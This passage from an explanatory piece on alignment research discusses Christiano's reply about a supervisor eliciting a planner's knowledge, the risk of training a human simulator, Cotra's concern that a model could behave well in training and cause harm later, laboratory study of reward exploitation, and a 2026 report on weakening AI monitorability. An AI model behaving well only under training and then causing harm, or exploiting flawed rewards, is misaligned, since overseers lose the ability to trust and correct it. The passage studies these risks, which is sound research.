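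His reply gives a reason to think the planner is less likely to gain knowledge that the supervisor could never have. It doesn't show that the supervisor will report what the planner knows, since training could produce a human simulator instead, as in the SmartVault example. Christiano acknowledged this gap and said his research focused on cases where the planner's calculations reflect something the supervisor's answers leave out.

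He also mentioned Cotra's concern that a model could behave well in training and cause harm later. Better evaluation may not prevent this, because the model could be unsafe even if every judgment during training were correct.

Christiano expected that researchers could study much of this before AI systems became dangerous, by getting systems to exploit flawed rewards in the laboratory and measuring whether a remedy worked. The time for such work may be shrinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee advanced AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Their evidence comes from tests of models before release, and doesn't establish whether a supervisor trained alongside a planner would keep pace with it.
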